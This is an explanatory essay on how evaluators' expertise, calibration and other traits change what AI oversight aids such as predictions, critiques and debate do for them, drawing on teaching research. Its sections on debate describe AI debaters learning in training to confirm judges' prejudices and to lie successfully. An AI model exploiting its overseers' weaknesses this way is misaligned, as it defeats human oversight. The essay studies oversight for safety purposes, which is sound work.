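# Individual differences among evaluators and the effectiveness of AI oversight tools

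## What it means for an oversight aid to depend on its user

AI oversight means checking whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. The evaluator, who does the checking, can be a person or another AI model. In debate experiments, researchers usually call the evaluator a judge. An oversight aid is anything an evaluator receives to help them judge better, such as a second AI's prediction, an explanation, a critique, a debate or a guide to doing one's own research. Trials of these aids usually compare average accuracy with and without the aid. The average can hide differences between evaluators, since an aid that helps a beginner may be useless to a specialist. Researchers who study these differences ask how much an aid's benefit depends on the person using it, and whether anyone could use that knowledge to decide who should check what, and with which aid.

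*Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026), an opinion piece by a practising lawyer, describes a business owner who asks a chatbot whether a late shipment gives her grounds to cancel a supply contract. The chatbot may well find the relevant clause, but a lawyer would also ask how she replied to the supplier after hearing that the goods would be late, because her emails could change the answer. If she doesn't know that the emails matter, she won't mention them to the chatbot or notice that its answer doesn't take them into account.

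Many people are in her position. Davies cites a survey by the legal software company Clio in which nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that people who go to court without a lawyer ask the muddled or incomplete questions most likely to draw errors from a model, and are also the least equipped to catch those errors. They infer this from related research and did not test how well such people detect mistakes. There is some evidence that lay people readily accept AI advice. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed UK adults legal advice from lawyers and from a language model, and those who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice. A second experiment gave the same result. This willingness does not show that people would fail to spot an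 error in the advice.

Now suppose the business owner could get help with the check. A prediction would be a second system's estimate, say an 80% chance that she is allowed to cancel. An explanation would add reasons. A critique would argue against the chatbot's answer, perhaps objecting that it ignores what she wrote to the supplier. In a debate, two AI systems would argue for opposite answers and she would pick the winner. A research guide would tell her what to look up and leave the judging to her. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a guide of this kind. Participants went online to check long answers by GPT-4, a 2023 model, and one group also had research guidance that GPT-4 had written. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer. In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to argue for, which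 is close to what an ordinary chatbot does.

Each of these aids leaves the evaluator a different kind of work. Critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but critics also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier experiments. She therefore has to tell real objections from spurious ones. To judge a debate, she has to keep two lines of argument in mind. Given only a prediction, she has to judge when to trust her own view over the machine's. Evaluators probably differ in how well they do these things.

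### Why the evaluator's limits matter

The question matters especially in scalable oversight, the search for methods that let evaluators supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Recchia and colleagues describe the usual setup as a weaker but trusted judge overseeing a powerful, untrusted model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) points out that this method relies on people's ability to detect and correct the model's errors. Training may reward errors that raters can't detect.

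Oversight aids are supposed to reduce the evaluator's task to a manageable size. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that drafts contracts several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second AI system could point to a flaw in a few lines, but a person would still have to judge, though now quickly, whether those lines really are a flaw given what the client wanted. The same document cites a suggestion by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell that debate will only help judges above some minimum level of capability, and experiments are needed to find out whether people are above it.

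How an evaluator compares with the AI system also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters to check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes among them 80.6%, and an AI rater that could search the web 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The majority votes were therefore more accurate than the AI on a subset that the researchers could pick out in advance, despite being less accurate overall. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that the strongest predictor of whether AI helped was whether the people or the AI did better alone.

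Evaluators also change with practice. As Jain and colleagues' raters improved, search results and evidence stopped helping them, and forms of assistance that pushed them harder towards the AI's verdict became harmful. Early results alone would have led to the wrong choice of aid for these raters once they had improved.

### Aptitudes, treatments and interactions

The vocabulary for such effects comes from research on teaching and psychotherapy. *Aptitude-by-Treatment Interactions in Research on Educational Interventions* (Preacher and Sterba, 2019) follows the field's founders in defining an aptitude as any characteristic of a person that predicts success under a given treatment. The word therefore covers knowledge and thinking style as well as ability. The treatment is what the experimenter gives to some people and not to others, in this case the oversight aid. Its main effect is the average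 difference it makes across everyone in the study. An aptitude-treatment interaction occurs when the treatment's effect varies with an aptitude.

Smith and Sechrest (1991) stress in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions* that showing an interaction takes at least four data points. If a trial recruits only novices and finds that a critique raises their accuracy, it has two data points, the novices' accuracy with the critique and their accuracy without it. These are no evidence that critiques help novices more than they help experts, because that comparison also requires the same two measurements for experts.

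The standard test is a linear regression. For evaluators it takes this form:

accuracy = b0 + b1(aid) + b2(trait) + b3(aid × trait)

Aid is 1 for people who have the aid and 0 for people who don't. Trait can be a score on any scale, but the simplest version has 0 for a novice and 1 for an expert. In that version:

- b0 is the accuracy of novices without the aid.
- b1 is the novices' gain, where gain means accuracy with the aid minus accuracy without it.
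- b2 is the experts' lead over novices when neither group has the aid.
- b3 is the experts' gain minus the novices' gain. This is the interaction, and if it is zero the aid does as much for one group as for the other.

In an invented example, an aid raises novices from 60% to 70%. Experts start at 80%, and two outcomes are possible for them.

| | Without the aid | With the aid | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
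| Novices | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Experts, if the aid helps them a little | 80% | 84% | +4 |
| Experts, if the aid harms them | 80% | 76% | −4 |

In both cases b0 is 60, b1 is 10 and b2 is 20, but b3 is −6 if experts rise to 84% (60 + 10 + 20 − 6) and −14 if they fall to 76% (60 + 10 + 20 − 14). Both are interactions that a paper would report as "novices benefit more", but they call for different decisions. If experts rise to 84%, everyone should have the aid, unless it is so scarce or expensive that novices should come first. If they fall to 76%, experts are better off without it. This second case is a crossover interaction, in which the treatment that is better for some people is worse for others. It is the only kind of interaction that gives an accuracy-based reason to withhold an aid from anyone.

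An average would hide the harm. With equal numbers of novices and experts, the main effect is a gain of 7 points if experts improve and 3 points if they get worse, so an aid that makes half its users worse still looks mildly useful. b1 is the effect for a person whose trait score is zero, so it equals the main effect only if the researcher has shifted the trait scale so that zero stands for the average person.

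Smith and Sechrest add a caution about interactions without a crossover. In the regression, a person's gain is b1 + b3(trait), which reaches zero when the trait equals −b1/b3. If experts fall to 76%, that point is about 0.71, between novice and expert. If they rise to 84%, it is about 1.67, beyond anyone in the study. People still more expert than these experts might then lose from the aid, and the study would show no crossover only because it included nobody expert enough. They might equally well not lose, because the forecast assumes a straight line, which data from two groups cannot test.

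### Who judges best, and who gains most

Studies of oversight aids often treat three questions as one: who judges best unaided, who judges best with the aid, and who gains most from it. In the example, novices gain most, but experts judge best both with and without the aid, even when it lowers their accuracy (76% for experts with the aid, 70% for novices). If an organisation moved its checking from experts to novices because novices gain most, its accuracy would fall from 84% to 70% in the case where the aid helps everybody. Where the aid makes experts less accurate, the best choice is an expert working without it, at 80%. The size of the gain matters when deciding who should receive a limited supply of aids, while final accuracy matters when seeking the most reliable verdict.

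The best unaided judge need not be the best aided one, either. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people and found that solving problems alone and solving them with an AI model are distinct abilities. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI but no better by themselves. Solving a problem with a chatbot is a different task from checking its answer, so we can only guess whether this carries over to evaluators.

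Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, separates professionals' accuracy with AI from how much they gain by using it. Among 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays, average accuracy was 90.09% without AI predictions and 90.61% with them. Among radiologists whose confidence was about equally realistic, those with lower unaided accuracy gained more, by 0.685 percentage points for each standard deviation in unaided accuracy. A radiologist who gains more may still end up less accurate than a colleague who gains nothing. Martin used split sampling, measuring each radiologist's unaided accuracy on cases other than the one used to calculate the gain, because one unlucky reading would otherwise both lower a radiologist's measured unaided accuracy and inflate the apparent gain.

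### The traits and how researchers measure them

Studies usually define expertise by group membership. *JudgmentLens* (2026), a study of how lay people read court judgments, recruited people who had been through legal proceedings but had no formal legal education, professional legal training or employment in the profession. Such criteria are easy to apply but rather coarse, because a landlord who has been through ten eviction cases counts as a novice while a new law graduate who has never seen one counts as an expert.

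Domain knowledge is what a person knows about a particular subject, whatever their credentials. Researchers can measure it with a test or by asking for an answer before showing the aid. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between two statements about a little-known technology and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read a debate and chose again. The first choice gives unaided accuracy on that item, but it is a noisy measure of knowledge because someone who knows nothing has an even chance of picking the right statement.

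Working memory is the capacity to hold and manipulate information over short periods. Psychologists commonly measure it with span tasks. In one such task, a person memorises a series of letters while doing a sum between each letter and the next, and is scored on how many letters they recall in the right order. An evaluator does something similar when comparing a long critique with the text it criticises.

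Need for cognition measures how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) traces it to work by the psychologist John Cacioppo and colleagues in 1984. People rate how well a set of statements about thinking describes them, so the score reflects self-reported inclination rather than ability.

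Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often that person is right. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured it by asking 732 people for the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. An answer of 80% means 80% confidence in "over 21", and an answer of 30% means 70% confidence in "under 21". The calibration score is the negative of the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, so higher is better and zero is perfect. Someone who is 90% confident on average and right 70% of the time scores −20 points. Caplin, Deming and colleagues then fitted a regression like the one above with two traits, ability and calibration, each with its own interaction with the aid.

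Because this measure averages across items, a person who is far too sure on half of them and far too unsure on the other half can get a perfect score. A stricter measure sorts the answers into bands by confidence and checks each band separately. Caplin and colleagues report that their results hold under alternative definitions of calibration, but the result for Martin's radiologists depended on the measure. Better calibration was associated with larger gains when calibration was measured by the average gap (p = 0.026), but the association was weaker and no longer statistically significant with ten confidence bands (p = 0.238).

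## Theories of who should benefit

The compensation theory predicts that weak evaluators gain most from an aid, because it supplies something they lack. The capitalisation theory predicts that able evaluators gain most, because only they can put the aid to use. In the regression for evaluators, b3 is the experts' gain minus the novices' gain, so it should be negative under compensation and positive under capitalisation.

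An organisation that accepts the compensation theory can recruit ordinary people and rely on the aid to make up for what they don't know. If the capitalisation theory is right, the same aid widens the gap between good and bad evaluators, and money is better spent on choosing or training evaluators first. The difference matters for scalable oversight because once an AI system knows more than any specialist, everyone who checks it is a weak evaluator, and an aid that only strong evaluators can use might help nobody.

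### Learners' strengths and weaknesses

Both predictions come from research on teaching. In the 1960s, experimenters who compared educational films with live teachers usually found no difference in average results. Snow and Salomon (1968), in *Aptitudes and Instructional Media*, objected that these results described an average student who didn't exist. They wanted researchers to look for teaching methods that worked especially well for students with low aptitude, and then to teach different students in different ways.

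Salomon's *Heuristic Models for the Generation of Aptitude-Treatment Interaction Hypotheses* (1972) introduced a compensatory model, in which the teaching medium performs a mental operation that learners could hardly manage themselves. Salomon's *Internalization of filmic schematic operations in interaction with learners' aptitudes* (1974) reported three experiments on whether films that demonstrate a mental operation most help learners who are low in the relevant aptitude.

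Snow (1976), in *Research on Aptitudes*, describes Salomon's experiments with instructional films. In two of them, learners had to notice details in complex paintings. One group watched a film in which the camera zoomed in on one detail after another, while another group practised noticing and listing details. The film helped learners who had noticed few details at the start, but those who were already good at it did better with practice. The third film showed how solid objects fold and unfold, and it improved spatial skill regardless of learners' earlier scores on spatial tests. Learners with high grades in language outscored the others without this film but scored lower than them with it. Salomon suspected that a ready-made method interferes with the methods able learners already have.

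Snow found a wider pattern in a large body of teaching experiments. When a treatment makes learners puzzle things out for themselves, the able ones can capitalise on their strengths. When it relieves them of difficult reading and analysis, it compensates for the weaknesses of the less able. Some of the treatments on Snow's list resemble oversight aids:

| Treatment | Less able students | More able students |
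|---|---|---|
| Elaborate or unusual explanations | Poor results | Good results |
| Encouragement to direct their own learning | Poor results | Good results |
| A simplified or broken-down task | Good results | Uncertain |
| Simplified demonstrations or models | Good results | Poor results |
| Diagrams and pictures | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

On this account, compensation can be true of some treatments and capitalisation of others. Snow (1986), in *Toward a Theory of Cognitive Aptitude*, offers a cognitive and a motivational reason for the pattern. A highly structured treatment disrupts able students' own strategies, and they may lose interest when it leaves them little to do. Less able students can't cope with the demands of an unstructured treatment, so they give up.

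"Able" may mean something quite narrow here. In one experiment that Snow reviews, Richard Mayer and James Greeno taught college students probability through either concepts or formulas. Students who already knew something about probability did better with concepts, and those who didn't did better with formulas. Scores on a test of general mathematical ability did not predict which method worked better in this way. Later research on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners hinders people who know the material, also emphasizes knowledge of the subject. The same evaluator could therefore count as able on questions about contract law but not on questions about tax.

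Snow's pattern must be applied to oversight with some care, because a student's treatment ends before the exam, whereas an evaluator still has the aid when giving a verdict. An aid can therefore compensate for low ability without teaching the evaluator anything. Otherwise the same reasoning should hold, and who benefits should depend on how much work the aid leaves to its user. Copying an AI system's prediction takes no skill, so a bare prediction should help weaker evaluators most. Debate should help abler ones most, because following it and spotting the bad argument takes considerable skill. A long explanation could favour either group, since elaborate explanations suited the abler students on Snow's list, but an evaluator in a hurry can skip the reasoning and copy the conclusion.

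Psychotherapy researchers use the same two terms, and both theories can easily fit one treatment. For example, *Prescriptive Predictors of Mindfulness Ecological Momentary Intervention for Social Anxiety Disorder* (2025) considers who might benefit from brief mindfulness exercises. Compensation predicts more benefit for patients with more severe depression and more avoidance, because the exercises repeatedly teach what these patients lack. Capitalisation predicts more benefit for patients with fewer symptoms and more self-compassion, and earlier studies had found benefits for such patients. If one of the two theories can explain any result, neither is much use unless researchers commit to a prediction before they see the data.

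### Debate as an amplifier

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell went further than capitalisation in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), arguing that debate might leave weak judges worse off. In these debates, training rewards each AI system only for winning over a human judge. The hope is that the most convincing thing a debater can say will also be true and useful.

In one of their examples, a person who will judge the debate asks where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Alaska's advocate objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but can follow the exchange and check the claim. Debate could thus lead people to correct answers they could not have reached alone. The honest debater shows judges who can check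 facts where to look, and points out biases to judges who are willing to correct them. A dishonest debater facing such judges should eventually run out of replies.

If a judge likes to hear a prejudice confirmed, debaters will learn in training to confirm it. A judge with strong confirmation bias might accept a misleading source and then refuse to listen to an explanation of why it is wrong. Training with such judges produces debaters who exploit these weaknesses, because that is the best way to win.

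Irving and Askell conclude that debate strengthens the reasoning of strong judges and worsens the errors of weak ones. If so, there should be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails. Capitalisation alone predicts only that weak judges gain less than strong ones, whereas the threshold model allows for a crossover interaction, in which debate helps strong judges and harms weak ones.

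Majority voting has a provable threshold of this kind, which is exactly 50% accuracy for each voter. Irving and Askell mention the result, Condorcet's jury theorem, when they discuss teams of judges. If 11 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, the majority will be right about 75% of the time when each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

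Irving and Askell described the threshold for debate as only an intuition and gave two ways it could fail. The region between clear failure and clear success could be very large, in which case many judges might fall inside it and the model would predict little about them. The threshold could also vary so widely between questions that even quite strong judges would be below it on many of them. They also did not know whether people in general are above or below the threshold. They thought the answer would depend on the type of question, whether the judges had training and what the debaters were allowed to say.

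One of Irving and Askell's informal trials suggests that format matters too. Two debaters argued about whether P and BPP, two classes of computational problems, are probably equal, in front of a lay judge who had little chance to interact with them. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected this easy mistake. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the same person could be below the threshold in one format and above it in another.

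### The search for superjudges

If ordinary people are too weak as judges, it may be possible to find better ones. Irving and Askell take forecasting as their model. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events significantly better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, so their early scores were not just luck, and they seemed less prone to cognitive biases. Their skill came from particular methods and habits of thought, and improved with practice and teamwork. Even ordinary forecasters still benefited measurably from a brief training in probability one or two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that similar research might find, train or assemble "superjudges", with whom debate could be trusted to produce good behaviour in AI systems.

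The comparison between superjudges and superforecasters is weak in one respect, because debaters in training adapt to their judge, while world events don't adapt to the person forecasting them. A superjudge's good record is therefore weaker evidence of future performance than a superforecaster's good record on similar questions. Later debaters will have had more practice at finding whatever mistakes the judge still makes. Irving and Askell raise the general problem when they warn that an experiment with unpractised debaters could show honesty winning even though more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully.

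Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up, so good judges are hard to identify by scoring their verdicts against correct answers. Irving and Askell therefore propose to start with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't. They also list filters that could identify good judges later, such as agreement with other judges, with people who had more time to think, or with known experts. Ideally a filter would work without an independent source of truth, though researchers would need one to test it. They warn that a filter could bias the choice of judges. Selecting for agreement with other judges carries this risk, because it would favour people who share a common prejudice over the few who don't.

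Credentials may also be a poor way to choose judges. Irving and Askell point to evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts, although there is also evidence that expertise reduces bias. They separate skill at judging from knowledge of the subject and ask whether judging skill transfers from one domain to another, which may be their most important question. Expertise often doesn't transfer, but the ability to evaluate an argument might. If it does, researchers could pick judges by testing them on questions with checkable answers, then trust those judges on questions without them. If it doesn't, success on the checkable questions would be weak evidence of how the same judges will do when a highly capable AI system argues about something new.

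### A model of knowing and deferring

A simple model shows why a weak evaluator can gain most from an AI system and still be poor at overseeing it. An evaluator faces questions with two possible answers and knows the answer to a share k of them. Without help, the evaluator guesses on the rest and gets half of them right. With help, the evaluator keeps the answers they know and defers on the rest to an AI system that is right 75% of the time. Then:

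- unaided accuracy = k + 0.5(1 − k)
- accuracy with the AI = k + 0.75(1 − k)
- gain = 0.25(1 − k)

A novice who knows 20% of the answers improves from 60% to 80% accuracy, a gain of 20 points. An expert who knows 70% improves from 85% to 92.5%, a gain of 7.5 points. This is pure compensation, in which people gain more the less they know.

The AI system gets 250 of 1,000 questions wrong. The novice knows the answer to 20% of those 250, so catches 50 errors and accepts the other 200. The expert catches 70% of the errors, or 175, and accepts 75.

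Help makes both the novice and the expert less accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong. The novice's accuracy on those questions falls from 60%, which was partly luck, to 20%, because deferring replaces a guess that might have been right with a wrong answer. The expert's falls from 85% to 70%. Their overall accuracy still rises because the AI is right on the other 750 questions, where deferring replaces guesses with correct answers.

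Which evaluator benefits more therefore depends on the comparison. A company that gives its staff an AI assistant will compare their performance with and without it, and will see the larger gain in the novice. In oversight, the AI system's answer already exists, so the relevant comparison is with accepting every answer unchecked. That would give 75% accuracy, which the novice raises by 5 percentage points and the expert by 17.5.

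This assumes that the AI system is equally accurate on questions the evaluator knows and questions the evaluator doesn't know. It may be less accurate on the latter, since some questions are hard for everyone. In the extreme case, all 250 errors fall on questions the evaluator doesn't know. Both the novice and the expert then catch none of the errors and match the AI's accuracy of 75%. The novice still gains 15 points, but the expert drops from 85% to 75%, because the AI is now right on only 50 of the 300 questions on which the expert defers. This is a crossover interaction, even though the AI's overall accuracy hasn't changed. The opposite pattern would help both evaluators. If as many errors as possible fell on questions the evaluator knew, the novice would catch 80% of the errors and the expert would catch all of them.

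### Misplaced confidence

So far, the evaluators have known which questions they can answer. Suppose instead that the novice wrongly feels sure about another 40% of the questions and gets half of them right. The novice now defers to the AI only on the remaining 40%. Accuracy with the AI is 70%: 20 points from real knowledge, 20 from the questions the novice is overconfident about, and 30 from deferring. Unaided accuracy is still 60%, so overconfidence has halved the gain from using the AI. It has also left the novice 5 points less accurate than the AI alone.

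The two novices would score the same on a test of unaided accuracy but differently on a measure of calibration. If feeling sure counts as 100% confidence and guessing as 50%, the well-calibrated novice is 60% confident on average and the overconfident one is 80% confident, though both are right 60% of the time. Caplin and colleagues predicted that, among people of equal ability, those who are better calibrated should gain more from AI. Researchers can test this prediction by measuring the same people with and without AI.

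Experts can have the opposite problem. Suppose an expert knows the answers to 70% of the questions, but trusts that knowledge on only 40% of all questions and defers to the AI on the rest. Without the AI, the expert still answers the full 70% correctly, though hesitantly, and scores 85% overall. With the AI, the expert gets 40 points from trusted knowledge and 45 from deferring, which also adds up to 85%, so the gain disappears.

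| Evaluator | Unaided | With the AI | AI errors caught | Correct AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Overconfident novice | 60% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Expert | 85% | 92.5% | 70% | 0% |
| Underconfident expert | 85% | 85% | 40% | 0% |

The overconfident novice catches twice as many errors as the well-calibrated one, but only by rejecting many more answers. This novice rejects 250 of every 1,000 answers, and 150 of those are correct. Someone who rejected every answer would catch every error but be useless, so the number of errors caught is a poor measure without the number of false alarms. How much each matters depends on the job. If a missed error could injure a patient and a false alarm takes ten minutes of a colleague's time, the overconfident novice may be the better choice, despite being less accurate.

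The harm from misplaced confidence also depends on how good the AI system is. Caplin and colleagues point out that overconfident people lose most when the AI is extremely accurate, because they override good advice, while underconfident people defer too much to a poor AI. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the novice's overconfidence lowers accuracy by 18 points and the expert's self-doubt lowers it by only 1.5. With an AI that is right 55% of the time, overconfidence lowers accuracy by 2 points and self-doubt by 13.5. An organisation that upgrades its AI may therefore find that overconfident evaluators, whom it had worried about least, benefit least from the upgrade.

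### Skill in using the aid

The model points to compensation because deferring takes no skill. Experiments with human judges have to establish whether people keep the answers they know and defer on the rest. Even if they do, debates and critiques don't give them a single answer to defer to, so judges have to work out which side is right, and some will be better at it than others.

A small change to the model allows for this. Let j be the share of unfamiliar questions on which an evaluator reaches the right answer with the aid. The gain is then:

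gain = (1 − k)(j − 0.5)

The term 1 − k is the room for improvement, which shrinks as knowledge grows. The term j − 0.5 measures how much better the evaluator does with the aid than by guessing. If j is the same for everyone, as when they all copy the same AI, novices gain most and the aid compensates. If j rises steeply enough with ability, experts gain most, as capitalisation predicts. If weak judges are so easily misled that their j is below 0.5, the aid harms them, as Irving and Askell feared. In this simple setting, the threshold is the level of ability at which j reaches 0.5.

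Judges with intermediate knowledge can also gain the most from a debate. Suppose three judges would otherwise guess between two answers whenever they don't know the right one. A novice who knows 20% of the answers and gets 45% of the rest right after hearing the debate loses 4 points of overall accuracy. A judge who knows 50% and gets 80% of the rest right gains 15 points, and a specialist who knows 90% and gets 95% of the rest right gains 4.5 points. Researchers who compared only the novice with the specialist would conclude that debate does little for anyone. A straight-line regression on all three would show gains rising with knowledge and would hide the middle judge's larger gain.

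## Experiments in teaching and therapy

Psychologists looked for aptitude-treatment interactions in classrooms and clinics decades before there were AI systems to oversee. They tried to match people to treatments by knowledge, memory, personality and preferred format, and matching by knowledge has held up best.

### Cronbach's two disciplines

The search goes back to Cronbach's (1957) lecture *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, in which he complained that psychology had split in two. Experimental psychologists gave people different treatments and compared the averages, so they regarded differences between people as noise. Correlational psychologists used those differences to predict who would do well at college or in a job, but regarded differences between treatments as noise. Neither group was likely to notice that the best treatment varied from person to person.

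In practice, the two groups' work conflicted. Engineering psychologists tried to simplify a job until anyone could do it, and every success made the personnel psychologists' tests less useful for choosing staff. Similarly, if an oversight aid brought all evaluators up to the same accuracy, there would be little point in selecting among them.

Cronbach wanted psychologists to assign treatments to get the best total result. Suppose half of an organisation's evaluators are novices and half are experts. With a bare prediction, both groups are right 75% of the time. With a debate, novices are right 60% of the time and experts 88%. The prediction has the higher average, 75% against 74%, so an experimenter who compared only averages would give it to everyone. Giving predictions to the novices and debates to the experts raises the average to 81.5%.

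A test can predict success well without helping to decide which aid each person should get. If experts beat novices with either aid, but both groups do better with the prediction, everyone should get the prediction and there is no need to identify the experts. Cronbach suspected general intelligence tests of this fault, because they predict success in every subject and so are a poor guide to which subject a student should take. A test of general ability might likewise identify good evaluators without showing which aid to give them.

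Cronbach's main example of an interaction came from Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna. Some groups watched a sound film about a small boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, while matched groups read the words of the soundtrack. Average comprehension was almost the same, but scores on a general mental test correlated at 0.77 with comprehension of the film and only 0.30 with comprehension of the text.

These correlations imply a crossover if the two versions produced the same average and the same spread of scores. Someone one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) above average on the mental test would score 0.47 standard deviations higher with the film than with the text, and someone equally far below average would score 0.47 lower. Cronbach had no explanation for this, and most people would not guess that weaker students would do worse with a film.

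### Plausible results that nobody could use

Cronbach and Snow's book *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977) reviewed the experiments that followed. While it was in press, Snow reported their conclusion that interactions clearly existed, and some were plausible and some replicable, but few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching.

Research on personality and teaching style began with a promising result that later became complicated. In a 1971 experiment by George Domino, one instructor taught four sections of introductory psychology, two in a structured style that emphasised conformity and two in a style that emphasised independence. Students whose personality scores suggested that they achieved by working independently did better in the independent sections, while those who achieved by conforming did better in the structured ones. Dowaliby and Schumer (1973) found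 a similar pattern for anxiety at a junior college. Anxious students learned more when the teacher did the talking, and less anxious students learned more when the class took part. Domino then replicated this result with students of English.

A teacher can run a tightly structured lesson in which students talk a great deal, so these need not be a single effect in which confident students need freedom and anxious ones need support. Peterson (1976) therefore varied structure and participation separately. One teacher taught a two-week unit to four high-school classes, 94 students in all, each with a different combination of high or low structure and high or low participation. The results roughly matched Domino's but complicated the account of anxiety and participation. Snow concluded that the hypothesis he and Cronbach had proposed was too simple. Peterson's design was weak too, because each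 combination had only one class, so anything peculiar to a class could be mistaken for an effect of the teaching.

Cronbach and Snow thought that most experiments in the field were too short and artificial to describe real schooling and too loose to reveal mental processes. They wanted large, long studies of a few plausible hypotheses in real schools, supported by laboratory work on what aptitude tests measure. Some later research has come closer to this. Preacher and Sterba discuss seven trials in early education, five on reading and two on mathematics, that randomly assigned learners, small groups or whole classrooms and then looked at who gained most.

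### Interactions within interactions

Cronbach came to doubt that such findings would ever produce general laws. In *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1975), he compared the problem to a hall of mirrors. If a treatment's effect depends on the person, that dependence may itself depend on something else, such as the teacher or the subject taught, and so on without end.

For evaluators, this means that b3, the difference between the experts' gain and the novices' gain, may vary with the conditions. Suppose that an explanation raises novices' accuracy by 10 points and lowers experts' by 4 when they check short contracts, so b3 is −14. With contracts too long for anyone to keep in mind, the same explanation might raise novices' accuracy by 10 points and experts' by 12, so b3 is +2. A rule against giving experts explanations would then make them more accurate on short contracts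 but less accurate on long ones. The effect of length might also depend on how much time people have, or on how often the AI system is wrong. Ten yes-or-no conditions of this kind make 1,024 combinations, and a typical trial covers only a few of them.

Cronbach also argued that "Generalizations decay" (quoted in Hogarth, 1985, *Why Bother with Experiments?*). In his view, a conclusion that once described a situation well gradually explains less of it, until it describes only the past. He thought that propositions about atoms have a long half-life and those about people a short one, because outside influences constantly disturb human behaviour.

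Fixed rules for matching aids to evaluators are poorly suited to oversight. When a developer replaces the AI model behind an aid, the aid's accuracy, style and types of mistakes can all change. In the simple model of knowing and deferring, just moving the AI's errors to questions the expert couldn't answer turned the expert's gain into a loss. A matching rule established with one AI model could therefore fail with its successor, even if both score the same on every benchmark.

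Cronbach's remedy was to describe each setting afresh and take exceptions as seriously as the rule. Hogarth thought this went too far, because even early generalisations are useful as working hypotheses if people remember that they hold only under certain conditions, just as a struck match lights only if there is oxygen. By that standard, "don't give explanations to people who already know how to check this kind of document" is a better hypothesis than "don't give experts explanations", because it states a testable condition.

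Hogarth also warned that acting on a false theory can prevent people from discovering that it is false. The example, taken from Lewis Thomas, is a New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid very early by feeling patients' tongues. The physician used the same fingers on each patient, which spread the disease and made the diagnoses appear correct. Following a matching rule can also hide its errors. An organisation that never gives its experts explanations can't see how they would do with them, so it won't notice when the rule stops being true. To find out, it would have to break the rule now and then, preferably at random.

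### The expertise reversal effect

Despite these difficulties, one interaction, the expertise reversal effect, has turned up across many subjects. Guidance helps people less as they learn more, and can eventually hold them back.

*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains the effect by cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory. People can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once, but experts can handle more detail because their long-term memory groups many details into one familiar pattern. A lawyer may take in a standard indemnity clause as a single item, while a layperson has to keep track of each condition and exception separately.

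Without guidance, a novice tries one thing after another, which leaves little working memory for learning. Guidance helps by showing the novice what to do. Experts already know what to do, but if they read the guidance, they have to compare it with their own knowledge, which takes up working memory they could have used for the task. For people in between, Kalyuga suggests that the ideal guidance would cover only what they don't know.

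Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller tested the idea in 1998 by following the same trainees from novice to relative expert in reading electrical wiring diagrams:

1. At the start, some trainees studied diagrams with explanations printed inside them, while others studied the diagrams alone.
2. Those with explanations did much better on the tests that followed. They were ahead by 1.67 standard deviations on operation and troubleshooting and by 1.89 on finding faults.
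3. All the trainees then had the same intensive training. When the researchers repeated the comparison with new material, the explanations had become less effective and the plain diagrams more so.
4. After further training, the group with plain diagrams was ahead, by 0.44 standard deviations on operation and troubleshooting and by 0.88 on finding faults. Trainees also rated the plain diagrams as easier to learn from.

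The first of these comparisons involved only 17 people, so the exact effect sizes mean little. The experiment's strength is that it tested the same people as novices and again after they had gained expertise. When researchers recruit separate groups of novices and experts, the groups usually also differ in age, ability or motivation, and any of these could produce the interaction.

Assigning expertise at random also avoids this problem. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students read an introduction to statistical data analysis, and some received a version with extra examples and illustrations, which made them the "experts". The students then used a computer program with or without explanations. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it.

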